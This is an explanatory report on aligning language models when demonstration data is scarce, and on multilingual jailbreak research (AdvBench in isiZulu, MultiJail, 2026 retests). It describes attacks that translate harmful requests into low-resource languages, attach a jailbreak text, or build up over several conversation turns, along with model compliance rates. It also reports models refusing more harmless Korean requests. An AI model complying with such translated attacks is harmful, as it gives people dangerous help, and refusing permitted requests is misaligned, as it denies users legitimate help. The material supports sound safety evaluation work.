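# Aligning language models where demonstration data is almost absent

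## How language models are aligned, and what is missing when examples are scarce

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Alignment is further training meant to make the model an assistant that answers requests, keeps to the truth and declines to help with serious harm. It usually begins with demonstrations, which are answers that a competent person has written or approved for the model to imitate. It continues with comparisons, in which people choose the better of two answers.

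Most demonstrations are in English, although people speak more than 7,000 languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier collections were almost entirely in English. Demonstrations are also scarce in specialist fields, since few people can write a correct answer to a hard clinical question and their time is expensive. These shortages affect safety as well as usefulness. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, found that a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in a language with little training data.

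### From prediction to imitation

Alignment starts from a base model, which has only been pretrained on a very large body of text. Given the prompt "I have spilled boiling water on my hand. What should I do?", a base model continues it the way similar texts continue. Because such sentences appear in both first-aid leaflets and forum threads, the continuation might be sound advice, another question, or a mistaken recommendation to put butter on the burn. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should have information about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers to questions about it.

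Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first correction. A developer pairs the prompt with a demonstration, perhaps "Hold the hand under cool running water for twenty minutes. Do not use ice or butter." Training then adjusts the model to make that answer more probable, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the demonstration, which has $|y|$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The token at position $j$ is $y_j$, and $y_{<j}$ is all the tokens before it. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training can change, and $\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$ is the probability that the model gives to the right token at position $j$. If the base model gives "Hold" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of the answer, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. Once training has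 raised the probability to 0.6, the token adds 0.5. The developer averages the loss over all the demonstrations and changes $\theta$ step by step to reduce that average.

The formula has no term for truth, safety or style. Training moves the model towards whatever the demonstrations contain, including mistakes, so the result depends heavily on who wrote them and whether they understood the task. Singh and colleagues give a Malay example of what they wanted, in which the prompt is a question about what nasi lemak is and the completion is a full paragraph on the dish, where people eat it and how they cook the rice in coconut milk. They also describe a contributor who submitted 3,684 items in English, Somali and Arabic. In at least some of these, the prompt was an extract of text and the answer was its continuation. A base model can already continue an extract, so items like these do little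 to teach it to answer.

### Learning from comparisons

After SFT, the model answers the question about the burn, but some of its answers are better than others. A developer samples two answers, one recommending cool running water and the other an ice pack. A person who knows some first aid marks the water answer as better, and the two answers with their label form a preference pair.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the classic way of using such pairs. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

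$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person shown the prompt $x$ prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, and $r^*(x,y)$ is the hidden score of an answer. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the water answer scores one point more than the ice answer, people prefer it 73% of the time, and a three-point lead raises this to 95%.

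Nobody can observe $r^*$, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate it. Its parameters $\phi$ are the ones that minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs. In this expression $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely:

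$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's sampled answers. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty for this change. Without the penalty, the model would soon drift towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

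Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the score of an answer as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term would be very costly to compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels and leaves a loss in which the language model itself does the scoring:

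$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. The average now runs over the stored preference pairs. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the water answer and halved that of the ice answer, the loss for this pair falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly produce the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

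DPO in this basic form trains the model on a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just produced.

### What the later stages take from demonstrations

A preference label ranks two existing answers, so it cannot supply a good answer when neither of them is good. Preference training therefore depends on SFT, though this dependence is easy to miss when demonstrations are plentiful.

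Demonstrations first of all show a model the format of an answer. This can take little data. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) got a Norwegian model to respond to prompts in a chat with a single pass over 1,000 curated English conversations, which took 31 training steps. Very small models can need much more. In *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 125 million parameters on South African languages and tested it on turning lists of facts into isiXhosa sentences. Even with three worked examples in the prompt, the base model scored 0.00 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Fine-tuning on 3,859 examples of the task raised the score to 20.65. Fine-tuning on those examples mixed with about 59,000 from other tasks, many of them labelling exercises, left the score at 0.00.

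Demonstrations also teach a model which language to answer in. Samuel and colleagues found that their Norwegian model was more likely to reply in English after a short English training stage. Its automatic fluency score was 87.5% at that point, then settled at around 93% within the first 50 steps of reinforcement learning as the model came to answer consistently in Norwegian. Reinforcement learning could correct the problem because the model still sometimes answered in Norwegian; if it had replied only in English, there would have been no Norwegian answers to reinforce.

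The same holds for quality, and simple arithmetic shows how much the starting point matters. Let $p$ be the chance that one sampled answer is good. The probability that a pair of samples contains one good and one bad answer is $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, half of all pairs give the labeller a useful choice, but at $p = 0.01$ only about one pair in fifty does, and in nearly all the others both answers are bad. Drawing more answers per prompt does not fully solve this. Samuel and colleagues drew eight answers to each prompt and rewarded each by how far its score was above or below the group's average. With $p = 0.01$, all eight answers are bad 92% of the time, and if the judge scores them all alike, the model learns nothing from the group.

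DPO has the same dependence, because $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is supposed to be the SFT model that produced the pairs. Where no such model exists, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute to reproduce the preferred answers. This is SFT with the preferred answers as demonstrations, and it works only if those answers are good, not just better than the ones they were compared with.

### Four things that can be scarce

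The pipeline depends on pretraining text, demonstrations, people who can judge answers, and tests that show whether the training worked. Any of these can be scarce while the others are plentiful.

The usual definition of a low-resource language considers only the amount of text available. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) follows earlier safety research in setting the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It reports that Afrikaans and Kiswahili (Swahili) each account for 0.0095% of the archive, isiZulu for 0.0011% and isiXhosa for 0.0007%. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) gives shares of 43.8% for English, 5.3% for German, 0.45% for Danish and 0.09% for Latvian, an official language of the European Union that falls just under the threshold. Together, these figures imply roughly 40,000 English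 pages for every page in isiZulu. The shares are rough because Common Crawl derives them by running a language detector over HTML pages and counting the main language of each, and the detector can identify only 160 languages.

Other definitions sort some languages differently. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) also uses a 0.1% threshold, but applies it to a language's share of web content, as measured by a survey company. Only 38 languages meet that threshold, and Hindi, with 350 million speakers, is not one of them. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) classifies languages by how much raw text and labelled data they have, and counts Hindi as high-resource. Zulu is low-resource under both definitions. According to *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), some researchers define the term by a lack of software tools or a small number of native speakers.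 A result for "low-resource languages" may therefore not apply to a particular language with that label.

Demonstrations are harder to obtain than text because somebody has to write them for the purpose. *Aya Model* (2024) describes human-written instruction data as far more expensive to collect than automatically assembled data. The largest attempt to spread the work, by Singh and colleagues, involved 2,997 volunteers from 119 countries. It produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, but the amount per language varied widely, with 14,597 pairs in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. In 12 of the languages, five or fewer people wrote all the pairs.

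Judges need the same knowledge as people who write demonstrations, but less time for each item. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, which is much of the appeal of preference training. Samuel and colleagues still needed 15 to 20 hours from each of the five native speakers they hired to compare the fluency of 300 pairs of Norwegian answers, or three to four minutes a pair. Excluding ties, an individual judge agreed with the consensus in 83% of cases.

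A shortage of tests is the least visible of the four, because a developer can train a model on poor data in a language and release it without seeing any warning sign. Translating English tests partly makes up for the shortage, but Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that translated safety tests miss harms rooted in a particular culture. They also conclude that African languages have fewer safety tests of any kind than the languages of other multilingual regions.

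### isiZulu, Norwegian and clinical English

isiZulu is short of almost everything except speakers. It is the first language of 14.6 million South Africans, yet when Lombard and colleagues pooled eight public sources and filtered them, they had about 320 million tokens of isiZulu to train on. Afrikaans, with fewer than half as many speakers, had almost 2.5 billion. They tried to balance the mixture by capping Afrikaans and English at a quarter each, and the model did worse, so they went back to a corpus that is 84% Afrikaans and English. As for demonstrations, a single volunteer contributed all the isiZulu in the collection of Singh and colleagues. The project relied on contributors to review one another's work within a language, a check that can hardly function with one contributor. Lombard and colleagues found five supervised datasets with isiZulu in them for their training mixture, and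 only one of the five, which consists of news articles and their headlines, calls for written prose. The others ask the model to sort sentences by topic or intent, or to tag words. None of that reveals whether a model gives a frightened person sound advice about a burn. Millions of people could judge such an answer, but someone has to find them, pay them and give them something to compare.

Norwegian has about 5 million speakers. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web pages in languages other than English, contains 32 billion words of Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, which is at least a hundred times the size of the isiZulu corpus. *Apertus* (2025) puts Bokmål at 0.78% of the documents in the same collection, and the share would stay well above 0.1% if English were included, so Norwegian is not a low-resource language by the usual definition. But it still has only about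 a thousandth of the text available for English. *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024) estimates that the 24 billion words of high-quality text in Norway's official languages would by themselves justify a model of only about one billion parameters. The paper reaches 11 billion parameters by starting from a model already trained mainly on English, adding text from neighbouring languages and repeating the Norwegian text.

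Norwegian lacks demonstrations. Samuel and colleagues knew of no instruction dataset that people had written in the language, and Cohere For AI's *Aya Dataset* lists Danish, Swedish and Finnish among its languages but not Norwegian. Judges were available at the price already described, and researchers had built Norwegian tests of reading comprehension, rewriting and summarising. A Norwegian base model can therefore write the language well even if no one has shown it how to answer a question.

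English has plenty of clinical text, and plenty of general instruction data from which a model can learn the format of an answer, but medical expertise is scarce. Almost any adult can learn to recognise the right advice for a small scald. If the patient is diabetic and takes blood thinners, however, a lay judge may well prefer the more confident answer to the correct one. Only a clinician can write a demonstration for such a case, and often only a clinician can compare two candidate answers. A machine can mark multiple-choice tests, but free-form answers need an expert reader. Comparisons save some of the expert's time, as Rafailov and colleagues suggest, though an expert is still needed.

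### Possible substitutes

Developers who lack demonstrations have tried several replacements. The most direct is to machine-translate English demonstrations into the target language. Another is cross-lingual transfer, which means training in English and relying on the change in behaviour to appear in other languages. A stronger model can write answers or refusals for a weaker one to copy. Some teams gather or select a small set of good examples instead of a large one. Others skip demonstrations and train on preference pairs. AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model, sometimes with a written list of principles to apply. In specialist fields, experts can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, which an AI judge can use to score each answer.

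## Harmful requests in Zulu and Swahili, 2023 to 2026

Researchers test whether a model's refusals carry over from English to other languages by translating a fixed set of harmful requests, sending each version to the model and measuring the unsafe rate, which is the share of requests that get real help. Two studies in 2023 found much higher unsafe rates in languages with little training data. Retests in 2026 found a smaller gap in most leading models, but a large one in some cheaper models and in some languages.

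### GPT-4 and the 79% figure

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful English instructions in AdvBench, a public dataset, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with nothing added to push the model into complying, and translated the answers back into English. Human annotators sorted the answers into harmful ones, refusals, and unclear ones that were nonsensical or missed the point. The table gives the results for seven of the languages, as percentages of the 520 instructions.

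| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of instructions for which at least one of the four low-resource languages (the top four rows) drew a harmful answer. The rate for isiZulu alone is 53%, and the four separate rates average 35%. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, these rates would combine to 84%, so the extra attempts are enough to explain why the pooled figure is so far above isiZulu's. The 79% describes an attacker who can try one language after another, not someone who writes only in isiZulu. The gap between groups of languages is still large when all are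 pooled the same way, with four high-resource languages reaching 11% and four mid-resource ones 22%. Lemofouet and colleagues repeated the 79% in August 2026 without mentioning that it pools several languages.

A second difficulty is that an unsafe rate depends on whether the model understands a request as well as whether it refuses, so a low rate can come from a failure to understand. In the Hmong row, GPT-4 had a lower unsafe rate than in isiZulu, yet it refused fewer than 5% of the requests. In most of the other cases it did not engage with the request. Sometimes it identified the language, translated the text into English, or mistook a computer script for a stage play. Among the Hmong answers clear enough to classify, 86% were harmful, compared with 76% in isiZulu.

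Yong and colleagues explained their result using earlier work on English. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had proposed two ways safety training fails. One is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where pretraining gives the model abilities over a wider range of text than its safety training covers. During pretraining, a model learns enough isiZulu from the web to follow a request and write an answer. Its safety training then uses mostly English examples, so refusal does not generalize as widely as the ability to answer.

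This account predicts that risk will be highest in languages where the model can give useful answers but that its safety training did not reach. isiZulu in 2023 fits that description. In English, the model can understand harmful requests but has learned to refuse them. In a language it handles very poorly, it cannot refuse reliably, but it cannot help much either. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, and Yong and colleagues wrote that they had shown how the safeguards fail but not why.

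### MultiJail: accidental and deliberate misuse

In the same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful English requests, in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They took 300 requests from a collection by Anthropic, whose testers had tried to provoke bad answers, and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Native speakers translated them into nine languages, including Swahili. Deng and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 in two ways. In the accidental test, they sent the translated request alone, as an ordinary user might. In the deliberate test, they added a ready-made English text designed to make the model ignore its safety training. GPT-4 graded the answers after Google had translated them into English. In a preliminary study, its grades had agreed closely with those of human annotators.

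| Unsafe rate (%) | ChatGPT, accidental | ChatGPT, deliberate | GPT-4, accidental | GPT-4, deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 72.06 | 0.95 | 28.25 |
| Vietnamese | 7.94 | 81.27 | 4.76 | 34.29 |
| Swahili | 7.94 | 83.49 | 6.35 | 43.49 |
| Javanese | 8.57 | 71.43 | 11.43 | 52.38 |
| Bengali | 28.25 | 83.17 | 12.70 | 38.41 |

Deng and colleagues concluded that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. That ratio comes from the accidental test, where ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers averaged 14.9% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 4.3% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Bengali accounts for much of the difference. ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was the same as in Vietnamese, whose share of the web is over a hundred times larger, and well below the 18.1% in Thai, a medium-resource language. The amount of text in a language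 therefore predicted group averages fairly well but was a poor guide to the rate in any particular language.

In the deliberate test, language mattered much less. The attached text alone raised ChatGPT's unsafe rate in English from under 1% to 72%, and switching from English to Swahili added another 11 points. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate was slightly lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. The deliberate test therefore mainly measures how well the model withstands the attached text.

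Deng and colleagues also ran the accidental test on open models, and the results for Vicuna show that an unsafe rate can be misleading on its own. Vicuna, which had no specific safety training, gave harmful answers to 57% of the English requests and 41% of the Swahili ones. The lower rate doesn't mean it was more careful in Swahili, since only 6% of its Swahili answers were safe and 53% were irrelevant or unreadable.

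In the same study, Deng and colleagues tried a remedy that needed almost no human demonstrations. Starting from a few English examples, ChatGPT generated 50 English prompts with answers, 15 of them dealing with unsafe requests, and translated them all into the nine other languages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the resulting 500 pairs. Its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0% in the accidental test and from 80.9% to 60.0% in the deliberate one. So few examples could hardly have taught the model much about harm or about Swahili, so the result fits the idea that it already had the knowledge but lacked the habit of refusing. The researchers varied the share of safety examples but not the set of languages, so it is unclear how much the translated pairs added to the English ones. As the share of safety examples rose from none to all, accuracy on two general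 reasoning tests fell from 47% to 35%.

### A retest in four African languages

In May 2026, Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, first with single requests from MultiJail and then with longer conversations. People labelled all the answers.

Most single requests did not produce harmful answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model's rate was lowest in English. With all models combined, the language of a request affected how often answers were irrelevant or nonsensical, but had no statistically significant effect on how often they were harmful.

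Marx and Dunaiski translated the requests by machine, translated them back, and kept only the 47 that scored much better than average on three measures of similarity to the originals. With a sample this small, a model that gave no harmful answers could still have a true unsafe rate of around 6%. DeepSeek's rate in isiZulu is based on about eight answers. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also old by the time of publication.

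Marx and Dunaiski compared their results with a 2023 rate of 83.49% for Swahili to show how much had changed. That was ChatGPT's rate in MultiJail's deliberate test, which attached the English text, whereas Marx and Dunaiski sent only the translated requests. The comparable 2023 rate is 7.94%. DeepSeek's rate in the retest was higher, at 13.0%, and the other models' rates, all below 10%, cannot be distinguished from 7.94% with 47 requests. The retest therefore does not show an improvement for Swahili. The evidence of improvement is stronger for isiZulu, where GPT-4 complied with 53% of requests in 2023 and no model in the retest exceeded 17.4%, although the two studies used different sets of requests.

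Longer conversations, in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages, produced unsafe answers far more often. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 of them in machine translation. The average unsafe rate was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa, so the languages with the least text had the lowest rates. But the conversations came from a collection of ones that had already produced harmful answers, which gives the original English wording an advantage.

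Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa to poor translation rather than better safeguards. Both languages had more irrelevant and garbled answers, and success rates were higher when the translation was better. When native speakers corrected the opening message and carried on the conversation themselves, the unsafe rate rose by 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. But it also rose by 15 points in English, where no translation was needed. Much of the increase may have come from the human testers adapting to the model's replies, which the automated replay could not do. Individual skill also mattered, as rates for different isiZulu testers ranged from 29% to 79%. In Swahili, which only one person tested, the rate hardly changed.

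### MultiJail on 13 newer models

In a much larger retest, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, sent every MultiJail request to 13 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, and collected 81,900 responses. The unsafe rate was 24.5% in the three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the four high-resource ones, which here include English. The researchers concluded that the gap had largely closed for frontier models (the most capable ones).

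Three of the thirteen models account for the whole of the overall 2.3-point difference, because the differences for the other ten roughly cancel out. The unsafe rate was higher in the low-resource languages by 17.4 points for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, by 9.4 points for EXAONE 3.5-7.8B, a small Korean model, and by 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 all had gaps of half a point or less. Lee and colleagues write in their summary that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google came within one point, but their own list gives Gemini 3 Pro a gap of 2.8 points.

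Lee and colleagues report exactly twice as many responses as the 40,950 combinations of their 13 models, ten languages and 315 requests, and they do not explain the doubling. They may have pooled MultiJail's accidental and deliberate tests, which would also explain why the unsafe rate in high-resource languages is 22%, when it was about 4% in the accidental test in 2023. If so, the small gap is less surprising, because language made little difference in the deliberate test even in 2023. Pooling the 2023 results in the same way gives a gap of about six points for ChatGPT and seven for GPT-4, so a fall to 2.3 points would still be an improvement, but a smaller one than a comparison with the accidental test suggests.

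Lee and colleagues report that the 2.3-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). With about 25,000 responses in one group and 33,000 in the other, a difference of that size would be more than six standard errors if the responses were independent. They are not fully independent, because every model answered the same requests, but the appendix does not adequately explain the reported p-value. The near-zero gaps for individual models are stronger evidence of progress than the test on the average gap.

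A smaller experiment also found a gap between English and other languages in Llama 3.1-8B. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 English requests and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages, or 9.3%. Swahili and Bengali had the highest rates, at 10.7% each. Both translation and labelling were automated. The paper treats the difference between 79% and 9.3% as a sign of two years' progress in safety training, but the 79% figure pools four attempts per request on a different model.

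### Lower risk in Korean

The appendix on MultiJail supports a larger experiment in which changing the language usually made models safer. Lee and colleagues wrote or adapted 1,235 requests about national security and public safety, and professional translators translated them into Korean. For 670 of the requests, the team also made versions that replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones, so it could separate the effect of language from that of setting. Three AI judges scored the answers of 14 models from 0 to 100 against a rubric for each request, giving more weight to more dangerous content.

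On requests not set in a particular country, 12 of the 14 models had lower harm scores in Korean than in English, and the average drop was about 10 points. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered scores by about a further 4 points. Korean is not a low-resource language, so these results do not carry over directly to isiZulu, but they do show that switching from English to another language does not necessarily weaken a model's safeguards.

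Part of the drop probably comes from how the team prepared the requests. Its testers had repeatedly refined many of them in English against American models, and a translation can keep a request's meaning while losing what made its wording effective. To check this, Lee and colleagues reduced every request to one or two plain sentences. The average difference between the languages shrank to about one point, but closed and open models differed. The five closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, still complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points. The five open models from outside Korea complied more often in Korean, by 6 points, as the 2023 studies had found.

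Marx and Dunaiski's conversations also began as successful attacks in English, and starting from attacks tuned to English is likely to make English look more dangerous than plain requests would. This may not fully explain why English looks more dangerous, since Lee and colleagues cite a separate analysis of many model configurations in which some frontier systems also gave more harmful answers in English.

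Lower harm scores did not always mean better judgement, because the models also refused more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many as in English. These extra refusals explain only part of the effect, since 12 of the 14 models gave significantly less harmful content in Korean when they did answer a harmful request.

### Refusal and misunderstanding in later models

Several tests from 2026 separate refusals from failures to understand, as Yong and colleagues did by counting unclear answers separately. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 16 models in English and seven African languages, including Swahili and isiXhosa, a close relative of isiZulu. They classed answers that neither helped with the request nor refused it as deflections. Across all their sets of requests, the average unsafe rate was 15.8% in English and 17.2% in six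 of the African languages. Refusals fell from 78% in English to 63% in those six languages, while deflections rose from 6% to 20%, so deflections replaced most of the lost refusals.

The table shows the results, as percentages, for 100 requests that translators put into each language without changing the setting.

| Model | English, harmful | Swahili, harmful | Swahili, deflected | isiXhosa, harmful | isiXhosa, deflected |
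|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 6 | 33 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 27 | 15 |

GPT-5.2 was almost as safe in isiXhosa as in English, so the gap is not inevitable. Claude Opus 4.8 was as safe in Swahili as in English but gave unsafe answers more often in isiXhosa. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, gave harmful answers to a third of the isiXhosa requests. DeepSeek-3.2 is especially informative because Lee and colleagues had found no gap for it on MultiJail. Their low-resource group did not include isiXhosa, which has less than a tenth of Swahili's share of Common Crawl. The requests also differed, but the gap may well persist in isiXhosa even after it has closed in Swahili.

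These rates depend on an AI judge, GPT-4.1, whose reliability varied by language. Akinode and colleagues had native speakers label 1,500 of the answers. The judge matched the speakers' majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. They did not run this check in isiXhosa, so the last two columns are less certain than the others.

Translated requests may also understate the risk. When Akinode and colleagues adapted the same 100 requests to African settings, GPT-5.2's unsafe rate in Swahili rose from 0% to 11%. The rate also rose in English, from 1% to 7%, so the new content, rather than the language, accounted for much of the increase. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) also found that requests adapted to a local culture exposed failures in open models that translated requests had missed.

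*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October in ten African languages, including isiZulu and Swahili. Native speakers checked and labelled the prompts, about half of which were harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol graded how well each model handled risk, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 97 in the African languages and 99 in English, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 83 and 88, and Llama 3.1-8B scored 32 and 76. The scores also cover the harmless prompts, so they are not rates of unsafe answers. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to the same family as the top-scoring model. In many cases, a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its answer was broken or incomplete. Azime and colleagues call this incidental non-assistance and warn that counting it as refusal overestimates safety.

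Better command of a language can remove this accidental protection. Akinode and colleagues tested models on a set of requests they wrote for African settings. Grok-4.3 deflected far fewer of the Amharic requests than Grok-3 had, but the unsafe rate in Amharic rose from 13% to 18%. The unsafe rate fell in the other African languages they could compare, so the outcome depends on whether a model that understands a language better also learns to refuse in it.

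Models that can use tools pose a further problem because they may act on a request before writing an answer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models a tool for fetching web pages and tested them in seven languages. The models used the tool for 47% of harmful requests in English and 67% in the other languages, and every model's average was higher outside English. Some of the answers that followed were harmless only because they cited difficulty with the language or were unusable, and by then the model had already fetched the page.

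## Measuring safety in 79 languages

The unsafe rate measured in isiZulu depends on the translator and the judge as well as the model. All three work best in languages with plenty of text, so they tend to fail together. A high unsafe rate in a language with little text may result from weak safeguards in the model, a translator that changed the request, or a judge that misclassified the answer.

The problem is most serious in tests that cover the most languages, because having native speakers check dozens of languages is expensive. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages.

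### Requests that were safe in English

Migone took the requests that a model had answered safely in English and measured the share that got an unsafe answer after translation. This share, called the bypass rate, leaves out requests that the model would have helped with even in English.

Suppose a developer sends 100 harmful requests to a model in English and in isiZulu, with these results:

| | Unsafe in isiZulu | Safe in isiZulu | Total |
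|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The plain unsafe rate rises from 20% in English to 34% in isiZulu, a gap of 14 points. The bypass rate is 18 out of 80, or 22.5%. Suppose translation also makes the model more cautious about the requests it answered unsafely in English, so that only 2 of those 20 stay unsafe. The plain rate in isiZulu then falls to 20%, the same as in English, but the bypass rate is still 22.5%.

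The bypass rate is relevant to attacks, since an attacker would change language only after a refusal. For someone who speaks only isiZulu, the plain rate is more informative. Chance also adds to the bypass rate. Model outputs are partly random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Sending the 80 safe requests again in English would probably produce some unsafe answers too.

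In Migone's results, mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Other recent tests found much smaller differences between languages. Lee and colleagues' retest of MultiJail found gaps of half a point or less for several leading models. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4% of plain harmful requests in English, 5.5% in Swahili and 8% in Bengali. Different ways of counting cannot explain a contrast this large. Even if we count only the 96% of requests that GPT-4o answered safely in English, as a bypass rate does, its rate in Bengali could be at most 8 out of 96, or 8.3%.

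Differences between models explain some of the contrast. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes an earlier version of Migone's study. Migone heads research at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and so has a commercial interest in the gap. The paper sorts the ten models, which it does not name, into four groups. In the group with the largest gap, unsafe rates were 20 to 25 points higher in low-resource languages than in English. In another, the rates differed by less than 6 points because the models were unsafe in every language. Without the names, readers cannot tell whether the ten include the models that did well in other tests. All ten must date from 2025 or earlier, so they are older than many of the models in the 2026 retests.

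Welo Data also used different requests. It drew them from five public collections, including AdvBench and MultiJail, and its total of 210,000 answers works out to about 266 requests per language. It mixed harmful requests with controversial and safe ones, and the topics included medical advice and misinformation, where it is often harder to judge whether an answer is safe.

The results also depend on which languages are tested. Welo Data found the largest gaps in the Nilo-Saharan family and in the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, isiZulu and Yoruba. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher there than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If 20% of answers in those Indo-European languages were unsafe, the rate in these two families would be 29% to 32%. Of MultiJail's three low-resource languages, only Swahili belongs to either family. The other two, Bengali (Indo-European)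 and Javanese (Austronesian), come from families where Welo Data found smaller gaps, so MultiJail may miss the worst cases. But GPT-5.2 was almost as safe in isiXhosa, also a Niger-Congo language, as in English, so the choice of languages cannot explain the contrast without differences between the models.

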